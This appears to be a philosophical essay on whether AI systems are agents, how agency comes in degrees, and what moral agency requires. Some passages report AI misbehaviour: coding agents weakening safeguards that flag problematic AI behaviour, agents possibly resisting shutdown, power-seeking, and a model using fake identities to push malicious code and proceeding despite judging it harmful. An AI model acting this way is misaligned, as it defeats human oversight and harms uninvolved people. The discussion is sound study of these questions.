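Whether an agent's best performance or its reliability matters more also depends on who checks the work. In mathematics, one correct proof is enough, and a computer can reject thousands of failed attempts, so best performance matters most. If your agent pays for cinema tickets without asking, you will care more about how often it books the wrong day. A brilliant but unreliable agent may rank high on intelligence, yet its users may have good reason to limit its autonomy.

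### Are they agents at all?

Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are agents. They grant that this is hard to defend if the mind works by processing information about the world, as many functionalists think. They argue instead from the enactivist conditions that Barandiaran set out with Di Paolo and Rohde, which require an agent to mark itself off from its environment, act by its own norms and be the source of what it does.

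On the first condition, they find it hard to say what the system is. It could be the text, the network's fixed operations or the hardware, which could just as well compute something else. None of these produces or maintains itself. Tools only add more candidates, since the agent might be the model alone or the model together with the surrounding program and its notes. OpenAI switched its Navier–Stokes agents to a better model partway through, and it isn't obvious whether they were still the same agents afterwards.

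They argue that a language model doesn't meet the second condition, because the standards it learns in training come from outside and nothing is at stake for it. They add that a model often carries on from a mistake until someone asks it to check, although it can then find the error. This applies much less to an agent that runs tests on its own code, since a failed test prompts it to check without a user asking. But the programmers or their company are still the ones who want the code to work, and nothing happens to the agent if the code fails.

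Tool use does more to satisfy the third condition than the others. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model answering a prompt to something rolling downhill, but they accept that the agent loop lets it partly escape this by "rewriting the landscape" it rolls through. An agent that works for hours after a single request is mostly responding to text it wrote and the results of its own tool calls. The original request came from a person, but most of the tasks employees do also come from other people.

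Barandiaran and Almendros's objection therefore still applies to tool-using agents, because they fail the first two conditions. But the vacuum robot and the chess program fail them for the same reasons, so the objection gives no new reason to exclude a coding agent if a chess program already counts as an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros also thought it too early to say whether such systems could even behave as if they were agents, because they did so much worse than people on tests of practical tasks. The results from late 2026 have largely removed that doubt.

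"Transforming Agency" describes a language model as a "library-that-talks", which performs tasks without acting. In the paper's terms, buying a ticket is an action when a person does it and an operation when a machine does it, and "task" covers what the two have in common. This nearly reverses Floridi's view that AI is agency without intelligence, because it accepts that the machine can perform the task but denies that it is an agent.

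Chai and Railton set a lower bar. They list seven capacities, each of which a system can have to some degree:

- representing its surroundings, its own state and what it could do
- having goals and directing its resources towards them
- working out the expected value of each option
- choosing and starting an action
- planning ahead and monitoring its progress
- learning when things don't turn out as expected
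- doing all of this without outside control

A sponge larva can reasonably be called an agent, since it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on the reef. So can a robot vacuum that learns a map of the room. A grain of sand that followed the larva's path would not be an agent, because the current would be carrying it. An AI agent that buys cinema tickets has most of the seven capacities to a greater degree than the larva or the robot.

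Autonomy differs from the other six on this list because it concerns how a system exercises them, so a system needs at least one of them to be autonomous. Chai and Railton also think autonomy can increase intelligence. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess, played better as its developers removed human input, because it could learn from the results of its own moves.

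People reportedly still set most of AI agents' goals, while the agents work out the plans and subgoals. If you ask for a film on Friday, for example, the agent may decide to read some reviews first. Today's agents are therefore below the top of the autonomy scale, where a system acquires new goals. But agents can adopt subgoals that nobody wanted. Chai and Railton worry that agents might resist being switched off because they couldn't then finish their tasks. EconoTimes reports that two of OpenAI's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI systems. An agent that can do this can loosen its own supervision, so its autonomy no longer depends only on what people permit.

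## Whether agency comes in degrees and whether two scales can rank it

An AI agent that can loosen its own supervision seems to have more agency than a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the vacuum cleaner seems to have more than a thermostat. These comparisons assume that agency comes in degrees, which can mean any of three things:

- Agents differ in degree, so one can be more of an agent than another.
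- There is no sharp line between agents and everything else.
- Agency has distinct levels, such as Misselhorn's steps from goal-directed agents to persons.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Adults differ in age, but legal adulthood begins exactly at the eighteenth birthday. Someone standing in a doorway is a borderline case of being in the room, but the people fully inside are all equally in the room. Misselhorn accepts the claims about degrees and levels but leaves open whether there is a sharp line.

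### The case for degrees

In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, Longin (2020) argues that agency comes in degrees by applying a strict and a broad definition of it to AI systems. The strict definition, Davidson's, requires beliefs and desires that cause the action. Longin adds that these states must get their meaning from within the system. A map stands for a town only because somebody made it that way, and Longin thinks the same is true of the states inside AI systems, so no AI system is an agent on this definition.

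For the broad definition, Longin applies the three enactivist conditions more loosely than enactivists do. On this reading, all AI systems are agents, because each has hardware or software that sets it apart from its surroundings, uses computing resources to affect those surroundings, and has a built-in aim such as reducing its errors. Both definitions put the talking humanoid robot Sophia in the same class as a program that helps doctors with diagnoses. Enactivists would reject the looser reading, but neither system qualifies as an agent on their own reading, so the definition still doesn't distinguish the two systems.

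Longin's solution is a scale with the broad definition at the bottom, Davidson's at the top and other sets of criteria in between. One of the middle levels comes from Stephen Butterfill and Ian Apperly's "minimal theory of mind", which explains how small children and apes might keep track of what others believe without having the concept of a belief. At this level, an agent links others' movements to goals, registers where someone last came across an object, and expects them to act as if the object were still there. Longin found that few if any AI systems met these criteria in 2020, so this level did little to separate the systems that the broad definition had grouped together.

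A definition also doesn't have to mark every difference. A mouse and a whale are equally vertebrates because size isn't part of what makes an animal a vertebrate, and biologists describe it separately. Longin has to show that AI systems differ in agency and not just in complexity. The best support for this is that they differ in features that definitions of agency mention, such as how they pursue goals and who controls them.

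People don't always fit the strict definition either. Longin points out that most of our daily actions are automatic. Someone who locks the front door while thinking about lunch is surely acting, but with less thought than someone deciding whether to sell the house.

The sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer, in *Technik und Handeln* (Technology and Action), start from a similar mismatch. Classical sociology says that only people act, but we talk about software agents and robots that do things for us. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer distinguish three levels of agency:

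- Causality is making a difference, from a brief disturbance to a lasting change.
- Contingency is being able to do otherwise, from choosing among preset options to generating new ones.
- Intentionality is the basis of rational behaviour that the agent can reflect on.

On Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer's scale, a speed bump reaches the level of causality when it slows a car down. A navigation system that picks one of four routes reaches contingency, and a driver who wonders whether the trip is worth making reaches intentionality. Misselhorn considers causality too low a bar for agency, since a boulder in a river also makes a lasting difference. But Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer want to describe how people and technology share the work of an action, and a full account of why cars slow down near a school has to include the speed bump.

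### Does rationality come as a whole?

Some philosophers deny that anything could be partly rational. Davidson, who denied that dogs have beliefs, held that beliefs come in networks with desires and intentions. If a creature must have most of the network to have any of it, nothing can be partway between having beliefs and having none, and the middle of the scale is empty.

Matthew Boyle argues in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) that reason changes how our perceptions and desires work, rather than being added to perceptions and desires that we share with animals. A hungry person can ask whether to eat, so on this view their desire for food would differ in kind from a hungry dog's. The person and the dog would then not be at higher and lower points on one scale.

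Davidson admitted that there are borderline cases. He thought the difference between having some beliefs and having none is dramatic, but it can still arise by degrees. A child acquires the whole network of beliefs over time. She may call a bush a tree at first, then learn that trees have trunks, and later that some lose their leaves. In "The Emergence of Thought", Davidson remarked that we have words for mindless nature and words for thought, but no good way to describe what lies in between.

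The conditions for belief that Dung borrows from Newen and Starzak partly fill this gap. They require that a system can combine its information with other information and with different goals, but only "to varying degrees". A robot that can use its map to clean and to find its dock, but not to look for a sock, partly meets this condition.

Boyle's argument is harder to answer, because a system could meet more and more of these conditions and still lack reason in his sense. But things that differ in kind can still be compared in some ways, as when we measure the temperature of both ice and water. Similarly, psychologists have given rats and toddlers versions of the same test to see whether they act for the sake of an outcome. If Boyle is right, a defender of the gradual view should say that the highest level adds something new, not just more of what the lower levels have.

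### Where agency begins

Suppose we change Shannon's chess program so that it makes a random legal move 1% of the time. It still plays to win. We then raise the share to 2%, 3% and so on. At 100%, the program is the random player, which has no goal.

On Dung's test, a chess program has goals if supposing that it wants to win helps us predict its moves. This supposition helps a great deal when 1% of the moves are random, but with only about one move in a hundred when 99% are. If any help is enough, the program stops being an agent only when all its moves are random. If the help has to be worth the effort, no exact percentage marks the end of agency. Programs with different shares of random moves still differ in degree, so agency can come in degrees whether or not it has a sharp boundary.

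Dung makes minimal goal-directedness the threshold for being an agent, because he thinks real independence requires a goal to pursue independently. He accepts that borderline cases probably exist, and asks only that a theory give a definite answer for most kinds of things. Misselhorn could adopt the same threshold, since her lowest level consists of goal-directed agents.

### Does calling machines agents hide who is responsible?

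Fritz and Brandt (2019), in *Verteilte Moral in Zeiten von KI?* (Distributed Morality in Times of AI?), object on practical grounds to calling machines agents to any degree. They think it adds confusion and makes it harder to see who is responsible. Their test case is the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which a control unit in the cars recognised the official emissions test, adjusted the exhaust cleaning to pass it, and switched this mode off for normal driving.

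Fritz and Brandt examine how three philosophers would describe this case, and come closest to agreeing with Deborah Johnson, who developed her latest model with Mario Verdicchio. On this model, the manufacturer's managers wanted the cars to pass the test, the supplier designed a unit for the purpose, and the unit made the cars pass. The people had intentional agency, while the unit had only causal agency. Fritz and Brandt ask why we should use the word "agency" for the unit at all, when we could call it a factor.

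Fritz and Brandt worry that using one word for all the participants makes them seem equal. They may be equal in a causal explanation, since the cars would have failed if any participant had been missing. But one participant can bear more responsibility than another, or none. Fritz and Brandt also fear that if ethicists stop focusing on responsibility, as Floridi recommends, they will excuse the designers and users of AI too quickly.

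In everyday life, though, we call things agents without excusing anyone. If a dog bites the postman, the dog did it, and the owner may still have to pay. Distinguishing degrees of autonomy can even help an inquiry. People wrote the Volkswagen unit's program to recognise the test, so they decided how it would cheat. Fritz and Brandt contrast it with a unit that learns from a mass of data and finds its own way to pass. Its engineers would have chosen the goal but might not have known about the trick. Calling both units "factors" hides this difference, which investigators would want to know about.

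Changing the vocabulary also wouldn't give people back control they have lost. Andreas Matthias argues that there is a growing "responsibility gap". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* traces this gap to complex technology that people are less and less able to control directly. Peter-Paul Verbeek, another philosopher whom Fritz and Brandt criticise, thinks that recognising the moral significance of technology makes us "more responsible, rather than less", because designers then have to plan for its influence.

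Fritz and Brandt are still right about careless uses of the word. A headline such as "AI agent deletes company's records" leaves out who gave the agent access. Anyone who reports how much autonomy an agent had should also report who granted it.

### Ranking three agents

If agents differ in degree on two scales, we might hope to rank them. Suppose we give illustrative scores from 1 to 5 on each scale to a robotic vacuum cleaner, a chess engine whose user approves every move, and an adult person.

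| | Autonomy | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 3 | 1 |
| Supervised engine | 1 | 3 |
| Person | 5 | 5 |

One agent outranks another if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on one. The person therefore outranks the robot and the engine. But the robot is more autonomous than the engine and less intelligent, so neither outranks the other.

This doesn't mean that the robot and the engine are tied. If they were, a small improvement to the robot would put it ahead. Suppose its owner stops checking on it and its autonomy rises to 4. It now ranks above its former self, but still neither above nor below the engine.

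We could force an answer by adding the scores up. Let w be the weight of autonomy, between 0 and 1, so that intelligence has the weight 1 − w:

robot: 3w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 2w

engine: 1w + 3(1 − w) = 3 − 2w

The robot ranks above the engine if 1 + 2w is greater than 3 − 2w, which is true when w is greater than one half. With a weight of 0.6, the robot gets 2.2 and the engine 1.8. With a weight of 0.4, the robot gets 1.8 and the engine 2.2. The person gets 5 whatever the weight.

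Choosing a weight doesn't settle the matter, because the result also depends on how we number the scales. Suppose we keep the weight at 0.6 but score intelligence from 2 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, by doubling every score:

robot: 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6

engine: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.0

The engine now comes first, although neither machine has changed. We could correct for the doubling, just as we can correct for a change from feet to metres, but we would still not know how many steps of autonomy are worth one step of intelligence.

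Multiplying the scores is a little better. The robot and the engine both get 3, and doubling the intelligence scores gives them both 6, so they stay tied. Something with no autonomy or no intelligence would get zero, which fits Misselhorn's requirement that an agent have some of each. But if a psychologist finds a new level of intelligence between the robot's and the engine's, the engine's score goes up to 4 while the robot's stays at 3, and they are no longer tied.

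The person stays at the top under all of these changes, because that place depends only on which scores are higher, not by how much. The order of the robot and the engine depends on what we want to know. Someone who needs an empty house cleaned overnight will care more about autonomy, and someone stuck in a difficult chess position will care more about intelligence, so they can rank the two machines differently without disagreeing about any fact.

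### Are the two scales independent?

Misselhorn counts learning towards both autonomy and intelligence, although the example treats them as separate. If the robot starts to learn, it might move from (3, 1) to (4, 2). A second robot that gets better at planning its route, without learning anything, might move only from (3, 1) to (3, 2). The learner then outranks the planner, but perhaps only because we have counted the same improvement twice.

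*A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Burgin, 2024) avoids counting a robot's learning twice by giving learning its own category. This category runs from "conservative" agents, which learn nothing, through agents that only remember, to agents that learn. The autonomy category covers control and dependence, and the intelligence category covers abilities such as inference and prediction. The paper also classifies agents by how they move, interact, cooperate and compute, which makes seven categories in all.

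The two scales may overlap even without learning. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, argue that an action done on someone else's behalf is not fully autonomous, because it follows that person's beliefs and desires. They therefore treat autonomy as nearly the same as intentionality. They also link adaptivity to rationality, since both depend on a model of the world.

If autonomy means acting on one's own beliefs and desires, a system needs a good deal of intelligence to be highly autonomous, so nothing could score 5 for autonomy and 1 for intelligence. But a system could be highly intelligent without being autonomous. For example, a brilliant chess adviser that never makes a move without permission could score 1 for autonomy and 5 for intelligence.

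Misselhorn's definition avoids this dependence because it is about outside control, which can vary separately from intelligence, as the remote-controlled rats and the wound-up clock show. But if the scales are kept independent, we may learn very little about an agent from a high score for autonomy. A richer notion of autonomy is more informative, but it also partly measures intelligence.

### Problems with a single line

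Wilson and colleagues also criticise rankings that use autonomy alone, such as the levels for self-driving cars. A robot might work unaided on an orderly factory floor but not in a chaotic public space. Another might find its own way around but rely on people to set its goals. To give either robot a single autonomy score, we have to decide how much each kind of independence counts, so we have to choose weights within one scale as well as between two.

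Wilson and colleagues nevertheless propose a single measure, called empowerment, for telling low agency from high agency. It measures how much an agent's choice of action can affect what the agent expects to observe next. They apply it to an agent in a T-shaped maze. The agent can go left, right or down to a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be in either arm, and the cue always shows correctly which one. Before the agent reads the cue, going left and going right have the same expected results. It has only two choices with different expected observations, entering an arm or going to the cue, so its empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Once it knows where the cheese is, each of the three actions has a different result, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If every action led to the same observation, its empowerment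 would be zero.

Empowerment gives a definite order, but it ranks agents by influence, not by agency as a whole. If an operator picked every move for an agent, the moves would have the same effects, so the agent's empowerment would be the same. But it would rank lower on Misselhorn's scale of autonomy.

### Dung's five dimensions

Chai and Railton suggest that it might be best to describe agents on many dimensions instead of looking for one canonical definition. Dung's theory uses five dimensions. He calls a system's scores on them its agency profile and keeps the scores separate.

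| Dimension | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks out certain states and maintains them | Chooses actions by what they lead to and how much that is worth |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Relies on learning more than on built-in knowledge, and can develop new goals |
| Efficacy | Affects a virtual world, or acts while a person supervises and assists | Acts on the physical world without help |
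| Planning | Has learned that some results are useful for getting others later | Makes coherent plans over long periods |
| Intentionality | Has something like beliefs | Reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them |

For Dung, one system has more agency than another if it scores at least as high on all five dimensions and higher on some. This rule put the person above the robot, and it also puts a cat above a bacterium. But a cat and a Go program may be impossible to rank, because the cat acts on the physical world by itself while the program may plan further ahead. Dung doesn't think we should always expect to be able to say which of two systems has more agency.

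Three of his dimensions (goal-directedness, planning and intentionality) are parts of what Misselhorn calls intelligence. Separating them is useful because an agent can be strong in one and weak in another. A Go program can look many moves ahead but can't reflect on its reasons. A seven-year-old can explain why she hit her brother and decide that it was a bad reason, but she may not be able to plan an afternoon. On a single scale of intelligence, one of them would have to rank above the other, or they would have to rank equally.

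The extra detail makes it harder to rank agents. Suppose that scores on n dimensions vary independently and that there are no ties. Whichever of two agents is higher on the first dimension has a one in two chance of being higher on each of the others. The chance that one outranks the other is therefore:

(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹

If the dimensions of agency are independent, the chance that one of two randomly chosen agents scores higher on all of them is 50% with two dimensions, but about 6% with five. In reality, abilities such as planning and reflection often go together, so more pairs will have a clear order. But each new dimension adds another way for two agents' order to differ between dimensions.

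Dung also leaves consciousness out of his profiles. Consciousness is hard to investigate, so if agency depended on it, people would disagree as much about which things are agents as they do about which are conscious. He allows that a system without consciousness might get the highest score on every dimension, but leaves open whether such a system is really possible.

He defends his five dimensions as useful, which doesn't show that there must be exactly five. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's list, for example, includes generality. His dimension of autonomy covers both starting one's own behaviour and learning, and someone comparing robots might want to separate the two.

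A better argument for keeping the scores apart is that they are more useful separately. Dung considers which AI systems might try to gain power over people. A system that does nothing until someone prompts it can't keep gathering resources by itself, and a system that can't plan far ahead is unlikely to carry out a long scheme. The ability to reflect on its goals has a less clear effect, since it could make a system harder to control or less likely to seek power. A single total would hide the scores that matter for these judgements.

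### Thürmel's changing profiles

Misselhorn (2015), in *Collective Agency and Cooperation in Natural and Artificial Systems*, distinguishes types of agents so that philosophers and engineers can discuss them in the same terms. In the same volume, Sabine Thürmel proposes a scheme for situations where people, robots and software work together. It has four dimensions:

- Activity runs from passive things such as hammers, through heating systems that react and traffic control systems that anticipate, to agents that set their own goals.
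- Adaptivity runs from complete rigidity, through simple conditioning, to learning from experience and planning accordingly.
- Interaction runs from none at all, through fixed scripts like those in electronic auctions, to free communication.
- Personification of others runs from treating them as having simple dispositions to treating them as something like human actors.

Activity and adaptivity describe what an agent can do alone, while the other two matter for joint action. A thermostat counts as an agent because it reacts, but Thürmel says it merely behaves. To act, a system must also be able to learn and adapt. She goes beyond Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer partly because their levels leave out learning.

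Thürmel's scheme separates the highest scores a type of agent can reach from the scores a particular agent has at a given moment. A rescue robot that can negotiate with other robots may spend the morning following a fixed route. It could then rank above a simpler robot by ability but level with it by current activity. The distinction also applies to people, since a sleeping surgeon still has the skill to operate.

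She also says users can divide each dimension into as many steps as they need for the systems they are comparing. This is reasonable for a description, but it means the scores shouldn't be added together. An engineer who divided activity into twelve steps and adaptivity into three would give activity more influence on the total without deciding that it mattered more.

### Degree and type

Fourie argues that even a complete profile does not determine what type of agency a system has. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, then sorts the eight resulting combinations by how widely people accept them.

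| | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | An adult: conventional | An adult who can sign contracts: conventional |
| Human collective | A nation: contested | Joint authors liable for libel: contested |
| Individual non-human | An AI system: controversial | An animal or AI system: controversial |
| Non-human collective | A company held morally responsible: contested | A company that can sue: conventional |

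Legal agency is the ability to create rights and duties through one's own actions. It is more than legal personhood, which is the capacity to have rights or duties at all. A newborn can inherit a house but can't sell it, while a company can sell one even if it has no employees and does almost nothing else. The law decides which of them can make the contract, regardless of how they score for intelligence.

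Fourie raises the possibility of legal agency for AI because of incidents such as a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 created several fake identities and tried to persuade a software maintainer to approve malicious code. A high score for autonomy might help explain how a model could do this, but not who is responsible for it. Fourie suggests that the law might one day recognise some AI systems as agents while still holding their developers and owners responsible. Lawmakers would then have to decide what duties such a system has and what a penalty would mean for it.

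They would also need a definite rule for which systems qualify, even if the underlying abilities come in degrees. The law already has such a rule for people. In many countries, someone can sign a lease on her eighteenth birthday that she couldn't have signed the day before, though she has hardly changed on either of Misselhorn's scales.

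## Why an agent need not be a moral agent

A moral agent is an agent that can act for moral reasons. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) gives toddlers as an example of agents without moral concepts. A two-year-old who grabs another child's toy acts on purpose, but we wouldn't call her a thief. Misselhorn considers a chess program an agent but not a moral one, because moral reasons play no part in what it does.

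### Why better chess does not help

Misselhorn distinguishes types of intelligence, and in her scheme a moral agent needs the type that deals with moral reasons. On the standard view, a moral reason combines a moral pro-attitude with a belief. For example, a woman who gives money to a famine charity thinks it is good to relieve suffering and believes that her donation will relieve some. A chess program has no counterpart of such an attitude or belief, since it chooses its moves only by how good they are for its side.

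Suppose a chess program is playing a nine-year-old who is close to tears after losing five games in a row, and she leaves her queen undefended. Her uncle, if he were playing her, might pretend not to notice. The program takes the queen because it does not represent the child's feelings. Making it faster would only help it find the capture sooner, and letting it play all night without supervision would only let it play more games in the same way. More skill at chess or more autonomy would not give the program any information about the child, so neither can make it a moral agent.

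This argument concerns only skill in one domain. A system with broader abilities might also reason about morality. A language model, for instance, can play chess and discuss whether the uncle was right.

The programmers could also give the chess program a setting that makes it play badly against children. It would then behave much like the uncle, but the programmers would have done all the moral thinking. Dividing agents into moral and non-moral is too coarse for a program like this.

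### Moor's four types

James Moor, who distinguished the power to decide from the ability to decide, also divided ethical agents into four types:

- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch is one if it reminds its owner to keep appointments.
- Implicit ethical agents have a design that reflects moral values. An aircraft's warning system sounds an alarm when the plane is too close to the ground, and a cash machine pays out the right amount. A slot machine that keeps people playing for as long as possible has a vice in its design.
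- Explicit ethical agents recognise and process morally relevant information and decide on the basis of it.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. So far only human beings do.

Misselhorn doubts that watches and cash machines are agents at all, because their moral qualities come entirely from the people who design or use them. The chess program is an agent, but it has no more to do with ethics than the watch does, unless it has the setting for children, which would make it an implicit ethical agent. Moor's types therefore don't rank things by degree of agency. A cash machine ranks above an ordinary chess program, although only the program pursues a goal by choosing among options.

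### Autonomy and ethical sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place autonomy and sensitivity to ethical considerations on separate scales. The table adds the chess program to four of their examples.

| | Autonomy | Ethical sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None |
| Child safety lock | None | Some, all from its design |
| Autopilot | High | Little or none |
| MedEthEx | Little or none | High |
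| Chess program | Some | None |

A hammer can drive a nail or crack a skull, but any morality in its use belongs to the person holding it. Wallach and Allen say a child safety lock has "operational morality" because its designers had children's safety in mind. They say autopilots and MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, have "functional morality", which is the capacity to assess moral challenges and respond to them.

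Even so, neither the autopilot nor MedEthEx seems to be a moral agent. The autopilot flies the plane without weighing moral considerations, and MedEthEx weighs them but doesn't do anything to a patient. Installing MedEthEx on the autopilot's computer would produce a system that scored high on both scales but still wasn't a moral agent. To be one, it would also need its moral assessments to affect how it flew the plane, and the two scales don't measure this connection.

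### Kant's merchant

Kant describes a merchant who charges every customer the same price, even a child who doesn't know what things cost. The merchant does this because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He acts in accordance with duty, but not from duty, since he would cheat the child if that were more profitable.

Misselhorn places explicit moral agents between this merchant and a person who acts from duty. Such agents have to recognise which features of a situation are morally relevant and respond to them. But they can't act from duty in Kant's strict sense, because they have no will and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law.

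Imagine two robots that set prices in a shop. One maximises profit and has calculated that cheating drives customers away. The other has a rule against exploiting people's ignorance and checks whether a customer is likely to know the usual price. They charge the same prices until a child comes in from a passing coach. She will never return or tell anyone what she paid. Only the profit-maximising robot raises its price for her.

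Michael and Susan Anderson require less of a moral machine. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) quotes them as saying that it only has to do what is morally correct and justify this by citing an acceptable principle that it is following. The profit-maximising robot could not meet this requirement just by printing a principle about honesty on every receipt, because it would not be following that principle when it set its prices.

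It is also unclear how much a machine has to recognise to count as a moral agent. If the robotic vacuum cleaner with an ethics module spares ladybirds simply by stopping when its camera matches a stored picture of one, it resembles the child safety lock. If it classifies the ladybird as an animal and counts harm to animals against an action, it is closer to an explicit moral agent, and it may also steer around a snail even if nobody programmed it to avoid snails. There is probably no exact point at which a designer's value becomes a consideration that the machine itself processes, as we should expect if moral agency comes in degrees.

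### Functional and full moral agency

For Misselhorn, explicit moral agents are moral agents in a functional sense. They need only quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which are unconscious states that play the roles of beliefs and desires. Full moral agents also have consciousness, intentionality and the capacity for critical reflection. She doubts that machines will ever have these.

Functional moral agency mainly covers the cognitive side of morality. A care robot might detect that a patient is in pain, weigh this against the patient's wish to be left alone, and decide to call a nurse. But it would feel no compassion, and no guilt if it made the wrong decision. Engineers could imitate some of the effects of guilt without the feeling, for instance by making the robot more cautious after a mistake.

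Functional moral agency also depends on humans. Misselhorn gives the example of a chatbot that recognises when someone is in a mental crisis and offers help. If humanity died out while the chatbot kept running, she says, it would no longer be a moral agent, because nobody would be left to give it this status or to interpret the pixels on its display. The last human alive, by contrast, would still be a full moral agent.

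The example is persuasive partly because a chatbot helps people with words, which are useful only if someone reads them. Suppose instead that a farm robot that looks for animals in distress frees a sheep from a fence the day after the last human dies. The sheep benefits just as it would have the day before, and the same internal states guide the robot. Misselhorn could say that these states are no longer about sheep, because they got their meaning from people. But then the numbers in a chess program would no longer be about chess either. Two chess programs left playing each other would stop being agents, unless she has some reason to treat them differently from the chatbot.

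### Agency without responsibility

Misselhorn holds that functional moral agents are not responsible for what they do, because they lack the consciousness, free will and intentionality that responsibility requires. She considers agency without responsibility the central feature of AI systems. On her view, people therefore cannot shift the blame onto a machine, though Fritz and Brandt worry that calling machines agents excuses people too easily.

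There may then be nobody to blame, which is the responsibility gap that Matthias described. Misselhorn discusses Robert Sparrow's argument that this gap could arise with weapons that choose their own targets. If such a weapon killed civilians in breach of the laws of war, it might be that nobody had programmed it to do so, could have foreseen it or controlled the weapon after launch. Sparrow argues that neither these people nor the weapon could then bear responsibility, so using such weapons is wrong. Ronald Arkin's design requires an operator to accept responsibility by entering a name and duty number. Misselhorn doubts that this is enough, since the operator may depend on the weapon's own information and can't stay alert for hours. Still, anyone who launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict or control it is surely responsible for taking that risk.

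Floridi and Sanders also separate moral agency from responsibility. They call some machines moral agents and possible sources of evil, but don't blame them. If a machine does harm, people can censure it or change its program. Behdadi and Munthe object that this approach settles too much by definition. We normally think that a moral agent who does something wrong is responsible for it and may deserve blame. Anyone who denies this for machines needs to give a moral argument rather than just redefine the term.

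In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma makes accountability part of what "moral agency" means. For Himma, a dog is an agent but not a moral agent, because it isn't accountable for what it does. The dispute with Misselhorn is therefore partly about words. The two could agree on what the care robot can do and on whether to blame it, but she would still call it a moral agent without responsibility, while Himma would call it at most an agent.

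### Does a moral agent have to be conscious?

Himma says a moral agent must be able to choose freely and know right from wrong. Someone injected with a drug that causes uncontrollable rage does not freely choose to lash out. Knowing right from wrong includes understanding moral concepts and basic principles, seeing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. Himma thinks both capacities require consciousness, because praising or punishing a being makes sense only if it can feel something like pride or shame.

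Carissa Véliz, whom Semler discusses, calls algorithms "moral zombies". In her view, a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are, though it doesn't need to have felt every kind of pain. Without that sense, it can't be moved by moral reasons or care about the people it affects.

Semler disagrees, and imagines a team that tries to build a moral agent but cannot make it conscious. The robot would need four capacities:

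- It has to act on beliefs and desires. These often involve no particular feeling, as when a traveller to Zurich packs a passport because she believes that Switzerland is a country.
- It has to have moral concepts. It could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and that causing it is bad, without knowing how pain feels.
- It has to respond to moral reasons. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, it has to notice the bystander, count the injury as a reason against that route, and be able to change its route accordingly.
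- It has to understand morality well enough to explain why an action is wrong and to draw the right conclusion in a similar case.

Suppose this robot injures someone, explains why this was wrong and offers compensation. Semler sees no reason why its lack of feeling should stop us from holding it morally responsible.

Véliz could reply that the robot only seems to understand, because it has never felt anything. Semler answers that people can understand only so much from their own experience. Someone who has been sad can't simply conclude that she understands depression, and we know it is wrong to hurt an octopus although we can't imagine how its pain feels. But everyone in these examples has felt something, and a person who has been sad has some experience to start from, even if she may be a poor judge of depression. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness,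 so the argument is partly speculative. Semler concludes, more modestly, that defenders of the consciousness requirement have to explain what feeling adds.

Himma's argument about shame doesn't fully explain why an agent need not be a moral agent. People blame dead generals for reckless attacks, and they don't excuse a swindler for being shameless. Himma can say that the general was once capable of shame and that the swindler may still be. But blame has other uses, such as establishing who did wrong and whom not to trust again, and these don't require the wrongdoer to feel anything. The argument shows more convincingly that punishing an unconscious robot would be pointless than that the robot could do no wrong.

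Semler and Misselhorn agree that a moral agent could lack consciousness, but only Semler thinks such an agent could be responsible for what it does. Semler has a very sophisticated future robot in mind and does not count simple chatbots as moral agents.

### Can a language model commit itself to anything?

Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that language models lack the kind of agency that responsibility requires. A responsible agent must be able to make commitments. Someone who promises to return a book understands what she has taken on, can tell whether she has done it, and can answer for it if she hasn't. Keshet says this requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker herself, and the ability to regard her actions as her own.

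A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the surrounding program usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. Suppose many people ask whether they should break a certain promise, and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" a probability of 0.1. About one person in ten will get "yes", although the model did no extra computation for their case, and Keshet does not regard this kind of variation as choice.

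Keshet is right about that, but random picking isn't essential to a language model. The developers could set the program to always take the most probable piece of text, so that everybody gets the answer "no". Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen anything. The argument therefore depends on the claim that the words mean nothing to the model, which is close to Searle's Chinese Room argument.

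Keshet also emphasises that models learn by predicting text. But further training makes their behaviour depend on how well their earlier answers did, so they do more than imitate human text. Still, being rewarded for success doesn't show that a model stands by anything it says.

A model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises and later justify breaking one. If a user puts both statements in front of it, it can withdraw one, so Keshet goes too far in saying that it has no capacity to reconcile them. But the model may take the opposite view in its next conversation, which makes it hard to hold to a promise.

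### Judging an act harmful and doing it anyway

If moral reasons guide a model, they should affect what it does as well as what it says. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could compare the two after a July 2026 test in which Mythos 5 used fake identities against people unconnected with its task. According to AISI (2026), nobody was harmed in the real world. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then replayed the situation in a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

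As researchers added evidence to the model's notes that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model more often answered, when asked separately, that going ahead would harm a real person. It still went ahead just as often.

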